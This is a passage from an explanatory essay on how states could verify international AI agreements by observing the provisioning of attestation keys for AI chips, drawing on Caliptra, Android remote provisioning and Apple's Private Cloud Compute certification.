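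But the commands don't show where the secret goes next. Caliptra's boot code writes it to an address that the company building the larger chip has wired in. The address should lead to the fuse controller. If it led to memory that the tester could read, the factory could copy every secret while sending all the right commands.

The order of the steps also affects who could have copied the secret. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the tester creates the secret only after testing the wafer, so people who handled the chip earlier had nothing to copy. The tester also sets a token that unlocks the chip's debugging tools during manufacture, and observers would want to know who else had it.

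### What observers can't see

A factory could follow every step correctly with a chip whose noise source is rigged, and the observers would see nothing unusual. Finding the rigged circuit would still take laboratory work on sample chips. The observers complement that work, which covers the chips' shared design, by overseeing the individual keys.

A rigged chip could also give away a good key later. In an ECDSA signature, s = (h + rd)/k, so anyone who can predict the random number k can calculate the private key as

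*d = (sk − h)/r*

because everything else on the right is public. A chip could therefore generate an unpredictable key in front of observers from both states, and reveal it to the chipmaker with its first attestation.

The chipmaker might also have copied a signing key before the observers arrived. They could count every signature made in the room and still miss those made elsewhere with the copy, or with a new provisioner key. To protect its Scribes' signing keys from theft, Google has each Scribe hold its key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. On restarting, the Scribe fetches an encrypted copy that no other Scribe can decrypt. A quorum of authorised people sets this up when the Scribe enters service. Outsiders would have to watch the setup too, because someone could keep a copy of the key during it.

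The states could instead divide a new signing key among themselves and the chipmaker, so that a certificate would be valid only if all of them helped sign it. But a verifier with its own list of observed keys doesn't need to trust any signing key, and Google has moved Android in this direction.

### Google's list of Android keys

Android phones also attest to their software, and manufacturers used to load the private keys for this at the factory. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) announced a replacement that was optional in Android 12 and required in Android 13. Each device now generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer extracts the public key and uploads it to Google, while the private key stays in the secure part of the device. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates more keys and asks Google to certify them, signing the request with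 its permanent key. Google checks the request against the uploaded public keys and issues certificates that generally last up to two months.

Google wanted to be able to restore trust in devices after a security failure and to prevent accidental leaks from factories. The design document, Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, sets the goal that nobody outside a device's secure components should manage its private keys. Manufacturers may sign certificates for the device keys instead of uploading a list, but Google discourages this because they would then have signing keys to protect. A newer version requires manufacturers who choose signing to pass an audit of their factory's physical security, signing equipment and incident response plans.

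An inspectorate that recorded keys at its own socket would have a similar list and would in effect enroll each chip before it left the factory. Google's version protects less against extra keys because the manufacturer compiles the list and could add a key that belongs to no phone.

Google planned a later phase in which the company that makes a phone's main chip also extracts or certifies the public key at its own plant. If the chip company and the phone manufacturer each kept a list of keys, an extra key invented by the phone manufacturer would be missing from the chip company's list. For AI hardware, the chipmaker and the company that assembles the servers could also keep separate lists, though this would help only if the two weren't colluding.

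### Adding a secret after delivery

Some chips allow an outsider to change the identity key after delivery. A Caliptra chip has one identity key that depends only on the factory secret, and a later one that also depends on random data the owner writes into the fuses. CHIPS Alliance gives the sizes as 512 bits for the factory secret and 256 bits for the owner's randomness. The chip goes through roughly these steps each time it starts from cold:

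1. The hardware decrypts the factory secret, U, which the fuses hold in encrypted form.
2. It uses U to derive the factory identity key, and then erases U.
3. It mixes in the owner's randomness, E, and derives the later identity key.
4. It signs a certificate for the later key with the factory key.
5. It uses the later key to certify further keys that depend on the firmware, and these sign the attestations.

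The later private key is therefore computed from both secrets with a one-way function, F(U, E). Someone who has U but not E would have to try up to 2^256 values. This also protects against a rigged noise source at the factory, since a predictable U isn't enough to calculate the key.

CHIPS Alliance says this should defeat an attacker who obtained the factory secret before the chip reached its owner and could use it to impersonate the chip. This assumes the attacker couldn't fully impersonate the chip on the day the owner registered the later key, and can't read the owner's randomness afterwards. An operator that received a factory database of secrets three years into an agreement would be in this position, provided it didn't know E.

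Registration needs care because the chip certifies its later key with its factory key. Anyone with a copy of U could also use the factory key to certify a later key of their own. The specification therefore warns owners not to rely on that certificate alone, and to guard against someone intercepting the exchange remotely. A draft from the Open Compute Project would let a chip declare that a key depends on the owner's randomness, but a program holding U could make the same declaration. An inspector who connected the chip to an isolated test machine would have better evidence. From then on, the verifier should reject any other later key that the factory key certifies.

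Caliptra's designers assumed that the owner wants to protect the chip from impostors. In an arms inspection, the owner is the operator, which may want to impersonate its own chips. If the operator chose E and got U from the chipmaker, it could calculate the later key and sign false reports on an ordinary server. If the inspectorate chose all of E, the operator would worry that a rival with influence over the chipmaker could forge reports in its name.

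Each side could therefore supply half of the 32 bytes held in fuses. The specification describes these as four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots in another, but both layouts split evenly. Each side would then know 128 bits, and even with a copy of U it would face about 3 × 10^38 possibilities for the other half. The chip would have to prevent each side from reading the other's slots. Both sides would also need to be present, because an operator working alone could write known values into every slot.

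The operator then has the chip in its building for years, so E has to stay secret inside the fuses. Caliptra stores E encrypted, but a whole class of chips shares the encryption key, and the chipmaker may know it. With the chipmaker's help, an operator could open a chip, read the fuses and decrypt E. It would have to open its chips one at a time and might destroy them, whereas a single stolen database could contain the factory secrets of all 10,000. The specification treats attacks that open the package as out of scope.

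Repairs are another weak point, because someone at the manufacturer might extract both secrets from a chip that is returned with E already in its fuses. Inspectors would probably have to treat a returned chip as untrustworthy, since nobody can rewrite the fuses. Because space is limited, a second-hand buyer may also be unable to add any randomness. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, which covers an open-source security chip, similarly separates the maker's identity from the owner's, and allows a new owner to set up the owner identity in the field.

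Newer identity keys could also reduce the danger from the recent findings about elliptic curves. Caliptra 2.0 signs each certificate twice, once using the P-384 curve and once using ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard that the findings don't affect.

### What Apple lets outsiders watch

Apple has had an outside observer monitor a similar process, though the observer watches the certification of finished servers, not the making of keys. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them during manufacture, before sealing the server and activating a switch that detects tampering. When the servers reach the data centre, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer unaffiliated with Apple monitors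 the process. Apple does not mention an observer for the earlier imaging. After these checks, Apple issues a certificate for each server's keys, and customers' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid one.

Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit covering the year to April 2026, describes how Apple issues the certificates. Apple keeps its signing equipment offline and issues certificates in ceremonies that can cover thousands of servers. Each ceremony requires people from three separate Apple teams, and each server has to pass five checks. Software carries out most of the steps, but it can show the data behind a single check so that someone can repeat it by hand. The software also confirms that the signing equipment hasn't issued any certificates outside the ceremonies. Treaty observers would need that last check to rule out extra keys.

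Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls were effective, but the audit gives only "reasonable assurance". It did not assess physical security at the data centres of three outside companies Apple uses. The auditors also caution that such controls can miss weaknesses in a manufacturer's design. For a rival state, a bigger limitation would be that all three teams work for Apple. Requiring all three to take part makes it harder for one dishonest employee to issue a certificate, but Apple's management could instruct all three to issue one.

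In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Because Apple didn't make these chips, it is closer to a verifier's position. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* doesn't mention observers at NVIDIA's or Intel's factories. Apple relies instead on a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, to which it can add entries but not remove them. For parts that could leak customers' data, it also requires attestation based on keys from at least two independent vendors. Someone with an extra NVIDIA key would therefore need a false entry on the ledger and probably help from a second vendor. This protects well against one dishonest company, but less well against a government that can pressure both vendors.

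### Chips that nobody watched being made

Observers can't watch an H100 being provisioned once it is in a data centre. Its device key never changes, and NVIDIA hasn't described any way for an outsider to add randomness to it. A firmware update might have the GPU generate another key from its own noise, but NVIDIA would have to write and sign the update. If the GPU could keep the new key only in working memory, it would lose the key whenever it restarted.

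Google has had to keep older Android phones on their original keys. Bayton's *key attestation root certificate change* explains that phones using the new system have had a new root certificate since 10 April 2026, while older phones with factory-installed keys still depend on the old one. Services that accept both kinds of phone have to keep both roots. A verifier could similarly keep separate lists for chips with observed and unobserved keys, and rely less on reports from chips on the second list.

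| Remedy | Works on H100s already in use | Extra keys | Undeclared chips | Key copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence tests at the data centre | Yes | Can expose them | No help | No help |
| Randomness from both sides | Apparently not | Can expose them, if inspectors handle each chip | No help | Makes a copied factory secret insufficient |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Yes | Can reveal the hidden work at monitored sites | No help at hidden sites | Can reveal the hidden work at monitored sites |
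| Replacement with chips made under observation | No, it replaces them | Keeps them off the list | Helps to count new chips | Prevents copying at the factory, if the design is sound |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem for any system built into AI chips, and says states may have to replace insecure chips. For new chips, it recommends thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for the parts that check firmware, protect data and resist tampering. Chipmakers would have to adopt those designs. Watching keys being provisioned would then be more useful, because observers could compare what they saw with a design that both states had studied.

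For chips already in use, states could turn to the external sensors that the same report proposes, some of which would record network traffic. These sensors would also need keys to sign their readings, but states could watch every key being made from the start. There would also be fewer keys to watch. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, so one sensor per server would mean 1,250 keys.

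Replacement could be gradual. If an operator replaced a quarter of its chips each year, starting with the oldest, all the unobserved keys would be gone from its declared data centres in four years. Inspectors would have to see the old chips destroyed, since the operator could otherwise move them to an undeclared site.

### When overseers deserve more trust than the chipmaker

Gloria Z objects that giving an auditor access to a chipmaker's manufacturing only transfers the need for trust to the auditor. That is largely true for a customer who reads an audit report, especially when the chipmaker chose the auditor. But a state that sends its own inspectors doesn't have to trust the chipmaker's auditor or a rival state's inspectors. Each state can keep its own list of the keys its inspectors saw, and investigate if the two lists differ.

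A third country with no observers at the factory would have to rely on someone else's list. If American and Chinese observers had independently recorded the same keys, the third country could be reasonably confident in the list, because either side would normally benefit from exposing the other's deception. It would have less reason for confidence if the two shared an interest in deceiving everyone else.

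Transferring trust to overseers is also safer when they have less power than the chipmaker had. Observers who record only public keys can't use their records to forge a report. A bribed observer could approve an extra key or ignore a machine that was copying secrets, but other observers might notice. Overseers who choose a chip's randomness or hold part of a signing key could do more harm, which is a reason to divide those jobs between rivals.

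Flashbots suggests several ways to keep the people who examine chips honest. Assigning them to chips at random would prevent a manufacturer from knowing in advance whom to bribe. Others would repeat some of their checks, and organisers could slip in chips that ought to fail. At a provisioning line, the inspectorate could occasionally submit a laptop's key in place of a chip's and see whether the observers caught it.

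The government hosting the factory could still obstruct the observers or send them home. The other state would know when that happened and could refuse to add keys made after that day to its list.
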